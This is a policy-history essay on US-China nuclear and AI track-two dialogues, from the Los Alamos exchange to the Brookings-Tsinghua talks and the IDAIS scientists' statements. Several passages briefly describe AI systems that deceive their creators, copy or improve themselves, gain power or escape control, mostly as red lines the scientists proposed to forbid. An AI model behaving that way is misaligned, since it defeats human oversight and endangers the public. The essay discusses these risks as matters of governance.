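In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA a classified Chinese document with information about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China's missile programme. That October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. All nine members, five Republicans and four Democrats, approved its *Cox Report* (1999), which remained secret until a censored version appeared in May 1999.

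On 6 March the New York Times reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist there. The table compares the accusations with what investigators and the courts established, according to Hecker and to Johnston and colleagues.

| Accusation | What investigators or courts established |
|---|---|
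| China stole designs of the most advanced American warheads | China obtained classified information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88. Intelligence analysts did not know whether it had blueprints. |
| China would use them in its next warheads | An intelligence panel thought China had probably used the information to guide its own designs, not to copy American ones. |
| Chinese scientists used exchange visits to gather intelligence and pick out targets | The Cox Report tied no specific loss to the exchanges. |
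| Lee spied for China | Prosecutors never charged him with espionage. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information. |

Lee had moved large amounts of restricted data onto an easily accessible computer, and Hecker calls his security violations egregious. But Lee spent months in solitary confinement before the judge released him with an apology, and in September 2000 the New York Times admitted that its coverage had fallen short of its standards.

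Wisconsin Project (2017) dates the loss of the W-88 information to the mid-1980s, about ten years before the exchange programme began, so the programme could not have been the source. The information could have been lost during earlier visits, since Chinese scientists were already touring Los Alamos by then. It could also have come from outside the laboratories, because many people in the Defense Department and at its contractors had access to it.

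China withdrew first. In February 1999 the Northwest Institute told the Americans that work on monitoring the test ban would have to wait. The civilian institute postponed a visit by American officials. Sha Zukang, China's chief arms control diplomat, cancelled a trip to Sandia because he thought a Chinese official's visit to a weapons laboratory would provoke more anger. Beijing then broke off all contact with the laboratories, and American agencies and members of Congress discouraged any attempt to restore it.

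### Was the exchange worth the risk?

The critics could object to the exchange without proving that anyone had used it to steal a secret. The Cox Report, as quoted in *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua 1999), argues that visits and conferences allowed Chinese scientists to meet American weapons scientists outside the official sessions, which made the Americans easier to target. It adds that the Chinese had misled Americans about their objectives, and that Washington had never properly weighed the risks against the benefits. Some of this criticism was fair, because visitors can learn which Americans know what even when an oversight group controls what the Americans say in workshops.

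Hecker's account gives the critics another argument. He thinks Chinese weapons scientists were less interested in particular secrets than in how Americans organised research, and that CAEP later rebuilt itself along American lines. A security officer looking for classified facts would not have noticed them learning this. But CAEP could also learn American research methods from open publications and from Chinese scientists returning from American universities, so closing the exchange did little to prevent it.

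The defenders replied that the Cox Report had ignored the controls, and Di Capua says that no discussion came close to anything useful to China's weapons programme. Wolfgang Panofsky, a Stanford physicist, complained in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation* that the report made no attempt to weigh the benefits of cooperation against the losses. The Chinese government argued that much of the information was already public. Laris (1999) reported in *Chinese Surfer Downloads U.S. Nuclear Data* that on 31 May 1999 the government had a man download technical details of American warheads in front of news cameras. This showed that China could learn a lot without spying, but it did not rule out that China had spied.

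Panofsky was less convincing when he argued that even the worst case would not be a significant military concern for the United States. At the time, China had about 20 missiles that could reach America. It may now have 600 warheads, and compact designs make it easier to put several on one missile. Hecker rejects the idea that China built its arsenal by theft, but he accepts that public evidence cannot show how much the stolen information helped.

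The defenders have the better argument about the programme itself, since nobody has traced a loss to it. Its benefits are harder to measure, and most of the people who vouch for them worked on it or on similar exchanges. The intelligence panel had recommended a separate study of the harms and benefits of laboratory contacts. Hecker says the government ignored this advice.

### Two conditions for starting again

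In January 2004 Hu Side, a former head of CAEP, told Hecker in Beijing that he wanted to resume cooperation. Linton Brooks, who ran the US nuclear weapons complex, had already written to General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, to say that the United States was willing. Qian wanted the letter to state that past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Brooks could get officials in Washington to agree to "legal" but not "beneficial", because the Cox Report had left them believing that only China had gained.

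Hu told Hecker that the wording mattered so much because Chinese media had repeated the accusations and the public generally believed them. Scientists who had spent their lives building the bomb found that even relatives and friends thought they had copied it. An American letter would have helped restore their reputations. The same report had therefore made each government unwilling to give the other the written statement it needed.

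Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration met Qian's conditions. Work on protecting nuclear material did resume, mainly with the civilian institute, and Americans helped secure radioactive sources before the 2008 Beijing Olympics. Chinese participants had orders not to use the phrase "lab-to-lab".

### The academies' talks

Throughout this period, the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on International Security and Arms Control also met with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control. CAEP scientists, including Hu, took part on the Chinese side, and the meetings continued after CAEP cut its ties with the American laboratories. In 2008 the two groups published an English-Chinese glossary of nuclear security terms, as the Brookings and Tsinghua experts later did for AI. Such a glossary can prevent misunderstandings. For example, the usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also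 suggests intimidation, so an American who calls a weapon a deterrent may seem to be making a threat.

Subject matter does not explain why the laboratory channel ended while the other survived. The laboratories worked on locks, alarms and accounting software, which are hardly more provocative than nuclear policy, and by 1998 they had also drafted a glossary of terms for protecting nuclear material. Subject matter did affect which work could restart, because both governments wanted a safe Olympics.

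Access to classified information made a bigger difference. The committee included people who had worked on weapons, such as Michael May, a former director of Livermore, but its meetings did not bring Chinese visitors to where weapon designs were kept. Any visit to Los Alamos could look like an opportunity for theft, whatever the visitors discussed. AI companies are in a similar position to Los Alamos, since export controls cover some of what their staff know.

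Sponsorship also affected whether an exchange could continue. The laboratories belonged to the US government, so they needed an official letter to resume the exchange, and officials who distrusted China could block it. The academy could continue without asking the Bush administration to say anything about the past.

The laboratories were also far better known than the academy's committee, which few people had heard of, so a newspaper could make a front-page story out of Chinese visitors to Los Alamos. Publicity about the exchange's security rules might have helped in 1999, but the Cox Report did not mention them, and most of the public had no other source of information about them.

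All these differences favored the same channel, so comparing the two channels alone cannot show which difference mattered most. Hecker's later career offers somewhat better evidence. He moved to Stanford University in 2005 and, with money from two foundations, held workshops with many of the same Chinese weapons scientists on nuclear security and terrorism, subjects close to those of the old exchange. The change of employer was enough to make the contact acceptable, which suggests that official sponsorship by a weapons laboratory had been the main obstacle. Even so, Beijing restricted foreign travel by the Chinese participants after 2013, so most meetings had to take place in China, and the Covid pandemic later interrupted them.

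The channels that lasted also seem to have had less influence. In a 2020 review cited by Hecker, Brad Roberts found that track 1.5 nuclear talks improved each side's understanding of the other's doctrine and terminology but led to no sustained change in policy and little reduction in mistrust. None of these talks gave Americans anything like the access to test tunnels that Agnew had in 1982.

Hecker visited North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010 and compared notes with Hu's group in Beijing after each trip. He had seen the country's nuclear sites, and Hu's group could compare its progress with the early years of China's own programme. Hecker believes that both governments understood North Korea's capabilities better as a result. He briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's on what he had learned, but says this had little effect on what they did.

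## The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and the pledge on nuclear weapons

In July 2019 Tsinghua University in Beijing held a session on AI at its World Peace Forum, a security conference. Brookings then proposed private talks on AI and national security, and the first round took place that October. By June 2026 Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) had held 14 rounds, in third countries or, during the Covid pandemic, by video. The arrangement resembles the nuclear talks between the American and Chinese academies. Participants don't visit weapons sites, and neither government has to formally endorse anything.

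The Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles, and the Minderoo Foundation of the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest have paid for the meetings. Most of the known participants are academics, think-tank fellows and former officials. Colin Kahl, who had run policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, was leading the American team by early 2025. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, says the Chinese team draws on a pool of nearly 30 specialists. She and several others described the talks at a public event in January 2025, and Brookings published the transcript as *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The two teams published nothing for the first few years.

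### Memos, war games and a glossary

Chris Meserole, who helped set up the dialogue, thinks that some of its most useful documents were among the memos each team wrote for the other before the first rounds. Some of these memos covered the ways AI systems fail. People who wanted to field military AI quickly could argue that caution was pointless because the rival did not understand these failures and would rush ahead regardless. According to Meserole, the memos helped to rebut this argument by showing that the other side's experts did understand the failures.

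That is a specific false belief, and it would be hard to write a competent memo on the subject without knowing it. But the worry was about armies, and the memos were evidence only about scholars. Like the doctors who had treated patients in Sverdlovsk, the Chinese authors could be entirely honest and still not know what their military was doing. *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, said the United States knew very little about how China's armed forces tested AI or prevented accidents. Five years of talks had evidently not filled that gap, since Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed the dialogue's war games, said in January 2025 that Washington had published policies on military AI and was still waiting for comparable Chinese ones.

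Schneider wrote her scenarios so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The early ones were short hypotheticals, some of them directly about AI and nuclear weapons. Later, when the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side in a crisis that an AI error had started. The two delegations took turns proposing scenarios, and Schneider found their choices informative because they showed which dangers each side feared most. A delegation has probably rehearsed its choice of scenario less than its answers about policy, though it can still choose one for effect.

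The teams also found that they used the same words for different things. The five official nuclear powers had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after about ten years' work, and Xiao says this encouraged the AI teams to try something similar. They settled for parallel lists: Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) gives definitions chosen by the American experts, often from US government documents, and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) gives the Chinese definitions. In February 2025 the teams proposed 20 more risk-related terms, and each side defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

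The American list applies "existential risk" to any event that would permanently harm a fifth of the world's population or make half of the world's infrastructure unusable, whereas many people take the term to mean the risk of human extinction. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because it deceives them or copies itself.

The two delegations have also published other work. Members of both wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (Sisson). *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) mentions a 2026 Brookings report on the dangers of AI in the hands of non-state groups.

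### The meeting in Thailand

A second series of talks, connected with the non-governmental organisation INHR, has concentrated on weapons that malfunction. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a meeting in May 2024, at about the same time as the official talks in Geneva. The article does not name the organiser, but it says the experts were completing guidelines for testing military AI. CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises similar guidelines from a two-year track-two dialogue and refers readers to INHR for the full text, so the Thailand meeting was very probably part of that dialogue.

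Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined the talks around 2020, when the participants were working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons, probably the draft published as the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems*. Shanahan recalls that the two sides talked past each other until both put their definitions on paper. The American definition covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. In 2018 China had told United Nations talks that it was concerned with weapons that nobody could stop once started and that could expand their own abilities by learning. A Chinese promise to forgo "autonomous weapons" would therefore cover far fewer weapons than an American listener might suppose.

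In one role-play, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon belonging to "Green-Land" to hit an aircraft and kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". The players quickly saw that in a tense period nobody would believe it was an accident. A former senior US official told DefenseScoop anonymously that this persuaded the Chinese participants to move from broad principles to details. If both armed forces had tested their weapons to a known standard and agreed beforehand on how to investigate accidents, someone could check a claim that a fault was responsible.

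The experts, who by the end included Indians and Europeans, agreed on 22 non-binding practices. They recommended tests in conditions close to real operations and a search for catastrophic errors, especially in strategic command systems. They also wanted governments to consider standards for investigating serious accidents and to publish parts of their testing procedures. The talks were not always cordial. When a Chinese official proposed a "75% safety level", the Americans asked whether he would accept a one-in-four risk of an accident, and he replied by asking what the toll would be: "One dead American?" The former official thought he might have been joking.

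The American participants in this series had unusually direct contact with their government. They met Pentagon officials before the Thailand meeting and were due to meet them again afterwards. The former official assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect intelligence for Beijing. He did not mind, because a report sent through intelligence channels would reach Beijing faster.

### The sentence from Lima

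Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). The USIP, a research institute funded by Congress, noted that China had never said this before. In NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026), Shanahan said the leaders could not have made the statement without years of "quiet dialogue" on the subject in track two.

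The idea had been public for years. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire traces it to the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission recommended that only people should be able to authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and that Washington should press Russia and China for the same commitment. The United States, Britain and France made the commitment in a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. China's public position was vaguer. The South China Morning Post reported that its disarmament ambassador, Li Song, urged great powers in December 2021 to show restraint in developing AI weapons. In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department official, publicly invited China and Russia to make the same commitment as the three Western powers.

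Meanwhile the Brookings and Tsinghua teams had reached the same view in private. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in the spring of 2024, lists among their shared understandings that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best documentary evidence for Shanahan's claim, because Brookings published it several months before there was any pledge to take credit for. But it does not say when the teams agreed, and official negotiations were already under way when it was published. Jake Sullivan, who was Biden's national security adviser, says in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, so the negotiations must have begun by the autumn of 2023.

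### Did track two make the pledge possible?

The dates alone rule out some versions of the claim. Forrest, who helped pay for the Brookings dialogue, said in January 2025 that the progress on nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". But the teams did not publish their first lists of terms until 30 August 2024, less than three months before Lima and long after Sullivan's negotiations had started, and those lists were not common to both teams.

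Shanahan's version is harder to test because it concerns years of conversation rather than one document. The obvious alternative is that the two governments agreed on the pledge without the dialogue's help. Sullivan says that Chinese officials were suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk. He also says that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so a bilateral statement would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Scholars could do little about Russia's position, but they could have helped ease Chinese suspicion, since a Chinese expert who had discussed the subject with Americans for years was well placed to tell the foreign ministry that the pledge was not a trap. No participant has publicly described doing so.

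The pledge may also have needed little help because it required so little of either country. When it was announced, Sullivan said that nobody had feared that either country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had been bound by its own policy since 2022 at the latest. But a pledge that required nothing would not have taken a year, and Sullivan later denied that it had been easy.

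Other people also proposed the pledge. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, for instance, argued publicly in 2024 for an agreement on human control among nuclear-armed states, according to War on the Rocks. Because a commission, a State Department official, several think tanks and two sets of track-two participants all recommended the same commitment, it is hard to tell from its eventual adoption which of them had any influence.

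Nearly everyone who has explained the pledge had some part in it. Shanahan and Kahl took part in unofficial talks, Forrest paid for some, and Sullivan ran the official side. An anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that without track two, AI would probably not have been on the agreed list at the earlier summit in November 2023. The Chinese account gives track two a smaller role. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow, describes a sequence of official meetings from Geneva to Lima and calls track two a "supplementary channel". His centre ran half of the Brookings dialogue and stood to gain from claiming more credit, which gives his account some credibility, but as a scholar in Beijing he also has good reason to credit his president.

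The track two dialogue probably made the pledge's wording more familiar to Chinese officials, but nobody has produced evidence that the pledge would have been impossible without the dialogue.

By Sullivan's account, neither government suspected the other of planning to automate the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the pledge did not correct a false belief. It also could not reassure anyone who did suspect this, because a government with such a plan would have made the pledge too. A speaker on ChinaTalk declined to call it an agreement and described it as the same sentence in two readouts. He added that neither country can tell whether the other will keep the pledge without knowing how AI is entering the other's armed forces, which both keep secret.

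The sentence also covers only the last step, the decision to use nuclear weapons. Qi Haotian, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, points out that AI will enter nuclear systems at many points, so the problem extends well beyond who makes that decision. A president could make it personally after a warning system has misread a radar signal and a second system has ranked the options. Sun thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines within those systems.

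### An official who used the channel

Beijing cut off military talks with the United States in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, had visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, the top China official on Biden's National Security Council after the cutoff, told NPR that American officials used track-two meetings to float ideas about how the talks might resume, including the rank of the participants and the topics. They then took the results back into formal channels and negotiated. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore the talks.

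Beran held the relevant post, and she says what the officials floated and where it went next. Nobody has given a comparable account of the nuclear pledge. She is not a neutral witness, because she is about to become president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several track-two dialogues. Her account also does not prove that the military talks would have stayed suspended without track two. Still, a historian could check the mechanism she describes against the files.

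In her case the ideas came from the government. Officials used private experts to find out what Beijing might accept while the direct military line was closed, and could have disowned the suggestions if they had gone badly. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team in the Brookings dialogue, similarly says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have total deniability about what track two produces. By 2024, however, the two governments were negotiating about AI and nuclear weapons directly, so they had less need of intermediaries. If track two contributed to the pledge, it probably did so mainly before the autumn of 2023.

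### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Participants have learned most clearly where they disagree. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by someone who has attended several track-two exchanges, says the two sides understood "AI safety" very differently. The Chinese participants mostly talked about existing problems, such as American chip restrictions, the registration of models with regulators, unlawful content and copyright in training data. The Americans talked about catastrophic misuse and about future systems that might deceive people or escape their control. Translation makes this worse, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

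An American who hears that Beijing takes AI safety seriously may therefore think Beijing is worried about losing control of a powerful model, when the speaker means content rules. Once this mistake is corrected, the two sides appear to agree less than before. Neither delegation gains much by inventing such a disagreement, so a report of one is easier to believe than a declaration of common purpose.

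The Chinese participants also explained why they distrusted American proposals. Some thought that the United States asks for guardrails when its lead is small and applies pressure when its lead is large. Others feared that joint safety tests would be used to spy on Chinese developers. Letting Americans inspect a model's parameters and code would probably be unacceptable, but promises would be hard to verify without inspection. American experts had suggested starting with shared methods for testing models, and a few wanted both countries to build an emergency shutdown mechanism into their most advanced systems.

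The division only partly follows national lines. In her contribution to the CISS collection, Xiao writes about loss of control, AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons in terms that most of the American participants would recognise. NPR reported that Chinese officials were thinking more about the stability of their regime and about making China's own hardware. Chinese scholars who spend years in these meetings may come to share American concerns that their government does not, and an American who knows China mainly through them could overestimate how much the two countries agree.

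The teams also compared expectations about AGI. Ryan Hass of Brookings said in 2025 that the Chinese participants had been more sceptical about when, or whether, it would arrive. One reason, according to Dong Ting of CISS, was that Chinese start-ups have to earn money quickly, while American investors can wait longer for ambitious research. Lu Chuanying, another member of the Chinese team, did not think current methods would lead to AGI. Xiao then pointed out that Chinese scientists disagreed fiercely among themselves, and that some expected AGI soon. This fits the view that some Chinese developers may be racing for AGI although Beijing is not.

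In 2026 the Americans also heard things that were more awkward for China. Shanahan told NPR that for the first time Chinese participants were saying they knew they were behind in some areas but that AI was too important not to discuss. Edelman was impressed to hear people from Beijing say that the technology was moving faster than their own government could manage. Admissions like these usually deserve more weight than assurances. The admission about being behind revealed less than it seems to, because CAISI had already measured the lag, and a country that wants Washington to relax its chip controls may not mind seeming weak. The admission about the government is harder to explain as a tactic.

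Samm Sacks took part in several track-two discussions in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 and left with a sense of "shared vulnerability". She thinks people speak more candidly when they do not have to reach a public consensus. Other organisers do ask for a consensus. In October 2025 the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations and a Chinese partner held four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing on the digital economy, including AI, and published recommendations and a list of the delegates in the *Consensus Agreement* (2025). A named delegate who has to sign a joint text has a reason to be careful in the discussion, but outsiders can see who agreed to what.

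### When governments stop talking

Scott Kennedy, who takes part in economic talks run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told NPR that track two dialogues can show each side the other's red lines and likely reactions, and can also buy time. But he said they need some support from both governments and cannot fill the "vacuum" in official leadership.

The record since 2024 supports his view. Official talks on AI stopped after one meeting in Geneva, while the Brookings dialogue held its twelfth round in February 2025 and had reached its fourteenth by June 2026. The two presidents did not agree to resume official talks until May 2026. According to Geopolitechs, an important reason was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws had alarmed Washington that spring. Because the unofficial talks continued throughout, they cannot by themselves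 explain why the official talks stopped or resumed.

They did keep people available who knew the subject and each other. NTI (2026), a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, reports that in a separate series on preventing accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, Chinese hosts invited American participants to a track 1.5 arms control forum in Changsha in 2026. The organisers planned the next round for Beijing in about October.

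## Closed meetings of AI companies and scientists with Chinese counterparts

Most of the known participants in the Brookings and Tsinghua talks were scholars and former officials, who, unlike company staff, seldom know what an AI company is training. In July and October 2023, people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva without announcing it. Also in October 2023, a group of scientists held the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). These talks are also private, but the participants sign and publish a statement at the end.

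### The Geneva meetings

The Financial Times made the Geneva meetings public in January 2024, and other outlets then summarised its report. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, the companies sent scientists and policy specialists, and the Chinese participants came from Tsinghua University and other state institutions, so the headline's reference to Chinese companies is misleading. DailyAI notes that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu were absent, and that Google DeepMind knew about the talks but did not attend.

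The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation that works mainly on the Middle East and North Africa, convened the meetings. The Virginia Star's *U.S. Firms Worked Covertly with Chinese Experts to Brainstorm AI Policy* (2024) quotes its founder, Salman Shaikh, as saying the main aim was to "underscore the vulnerabilities, risks and opportunities" of widely used AI models. Participants said they had discussed the risks and ways to encourage investment in safety research. One expected more meetings, on technical proposals for making AI systems fit each society's legal and cultural standards. That phrase is as ambiguous as "AI safety" was in the track-two talks, so the two sides would have learned little about each other by agreeing on it.

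Governments knew about the talks, although Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging with Chinese* (2024) called them clandestine. An unnamed negotiator told the Financial Times that the organisers had briefed officials from the White House, Britain and China beforehand. Il Sole 24 Ore names none of the participants, gives no agenda and does not report whether any official asked afterwards what had been said. Further rounds may have followed without publicity.

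Given the institutions involved, the meetings were better suited to correcting Chinese errors about American companies than American errors about Chinese ones. The Americans and Canadians could describe how their own companies tested models. A Tsinghua professor could describe Chinese research and the mood among regulators, but probably not what ByteDance was training. The group left out some of the largest Chinese companies that would have had to follow international standards, although one source said such standards were impossible "without an agreement between this group of actors".

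### The signed statements

Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua founded IDAIS. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. The Safe AI Forum organises the series, which had included five meetings by spring 2026, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

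| Meeting | Date | Main subject of the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley, near Oxford | October 2023 | Spending on safety, and shutting down dangerous systems |
| Beijing | March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice | September 2024 | How developers could show that they respect the red lines |
| Shanghai | July 2025 | AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend |
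| London | April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors |

The signatories at Ditchley asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also proposed that developers immediately shut down every copy of a system that crossed a red line. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes both passages.

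The Beijing meeting produced IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which rules out systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and assistance, that "unduly" increase their own power, or that "substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction. It also rules out systems that carry out cyberattacks or deceive their creators. Words like "unduly" leave much to the judgment of whoever applies them, which in practice would be the developer.

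The Venice plan, published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, would require developers to prove to their own country's authorities that their systems stay within the red lines. Countries could enforce this on each other by closing their markets to developers that did not comply. American officials would still depend on Chinese regulators' word about Chinese models, and vice versa, so IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also calls for research into independent verification. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* mentions another appeal for international cooperation from the Shanghai meeting.

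Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) contains the full text of the London statement. The signatories predicted that within a year "non-state actors with minimal capacity" would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted these measures in a legal compact because voluntary promises were not enough. They also recommended removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models, since nobody can recall these models after release.

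Americans and Chinese can agree more easily about criminals and terrorists than about each other's models, because neither government has to admit anything about its own programme or accept a limit on its armed forces. For the same reason, a reader in Washington can learn very little from the statement about what the Chinese government or Chinese companies intend.

By April 2026, the signatories of the London text were describing AI systems that could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. Such systems are at least close to the red line on cyberattacks that the signatories had drawn in Beijing two years earlier. The Ditchley statement would have required shutting these systems down, but the signatories asked only for identity checks on users and early access for defenders. This is more realistic, but it suggests that the original red lines were not going to hold.

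### Do the signatories speak for the people who build the systems?

The most prominent signatories work at universities. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, lists Yao as a signatory of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, as a signatory of the Beijing and Venice statements. Wasil and Durgin's list of major signatories from the Beijing meeting adds Russell, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhang HongJiang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of AI, but nobody from an American AI company. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu, so he knows how a large developer works, but he no longer decides which models a company trains.

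Some Chinese company leaders did sign in Beijing, according to a footnote in *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024). On the second day the scientists also presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, also from FAR.AI, reports that the officials were enthusiastic. Expressing enthusiasm at a meeting did not commit them to anything, and the report comes from an organisation that supports the project. Still, the scientists put their proposal directly to people with power over Chinese AI, which the Geneva meetings are not known to have done.

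Western AI developers have endorsed similar ideas elsewhere. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed a separate public appeal for binding red lines, according to CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026*. On 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed "Pacing the Frontier". Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* quotes their warning that they "could be close to automating AI research", which concerns much the same danger as the Beijing red line on self-improvement. Many developers therefore share the IDAIS scientists' fears, but this does not commit them to stop, and no scientist can make that commitment for a company.

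### Traces in policy and practice

In China, the best candidate for a policy influenced by the dialogues is a set of safety requirements for generative AI that the standards committee TC260 issued in February 2024. The committee tells companies to be careful with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. These concerns resemble the Beijing red lines, but the Beijing meeting took place a month later, so its statement was not the source. The scientists and the committee may have drawn on the same earlier ideas, or the private discussions may have influenced the committee before the statement appeared.

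A second candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, five months after the Venice signatories had urged states to set up AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) names Yao among the association's leading figures. As of June 2025 the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government, and did not seem set up to test models on any scale. Britain and the United States already had safety institutes, so Beijing had an obvious reason to want a counterpart even without the Venice statement. Yao's position matters more than the statement because it gives a founder of IDAIS a regular way to advise the Chinese government, which few participants in closed talks have.

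There is less evidence from companies. Z.ai joined the corporate safety pledges at the Seoul summit in 2024, and its two-week delay in August 2026 was the kind of step the London signatories had recommended four months earlier. However, Anthropic's Mythos had alarmed governments that spring, so any developer with a strong hacking model would have had reason to hesitate.

### What public documents can and cannot show

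If the signatories cannot speak for developers, the developers' own documents may still show their positions. For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 44 government and company documents in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They read the documents in their original languages and tagged 430 passages by type of risk or regulation. Two of the researchers independently judged how far the two countries agreed on each subject, then settled their differences by discussion.

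They found strong agreement on two risks (unreliable systems and users' lack of information about them) and two approaches to governance (using AI to improve safety and bringing different groups together to discuss it). Agreement was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, bias and model testing, and weak on privacy, liability and the disclosure of information.

Tencent had described American tests for dangerous capabilities in one of its papers, so at least one Chinese developer knew about them. Both countries "test for chemical risks," but they agree less than that phrase suggests. CAICT, a Chinese state-linked institute, put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. It was checking whether a model would produce forbidden content, whereas American officials wanted to know whether a model made a weapon easier to build. TC260 added a reference to chemical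 and biological weapons in 2024 but removed it from a later draft.

The comparison is also lopsided. About 85% of the American passages come from the executive branch, many of them from an order by President Biden that President Trump has since cancelled, while almost half of the Chinese passages come from companies. American AI companies contributed just 22 passages from three documents. The lead author works for the Safe AI Forum, which organises IDAIS, and so has an interest in finding promising topics for dialogue. The paper suggested that governments discuss, among other topics, how to keep advanced AI from non-state actors, and this became the subject of the London meeting a year later.

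Wasil and Durgin had the narrower aim of finding people who publicly acknowledged extreme risks from AI, and did not try to measure how many others dismissed them. They searched for statements using the Chinese term for AGI, adding terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment" as they found them. They found scientists in both countries who feared the loss of human control and an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. They described those in China who worried about human extinction as an "influential minority".

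The quotations, including one from Zhang Ya-Qin comparing AI to nuclear technology, are good evidence that some people in China take such risks seriously. They cannot show how common the concern is, and they are not independent of IDAIS, since several come from its own statements.

Neither study can show what anyone privately believes. A chief executive may publish a safety paper to please a regulator while thinking the danger is exaggerated, or hide real fear to avoid alarming investors. Siddiqui and colleagues reduced this problem a little by leaving out international declarations, which governments write partly for foreigners. A binding rule that costs domestic companies money is better evidence of concern than a speech in London. But the text of a rule does not show whether anyone follows it, and Siddiqui and colleagues recommend interviewing experts to fill such gaps.

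### What company staff may say

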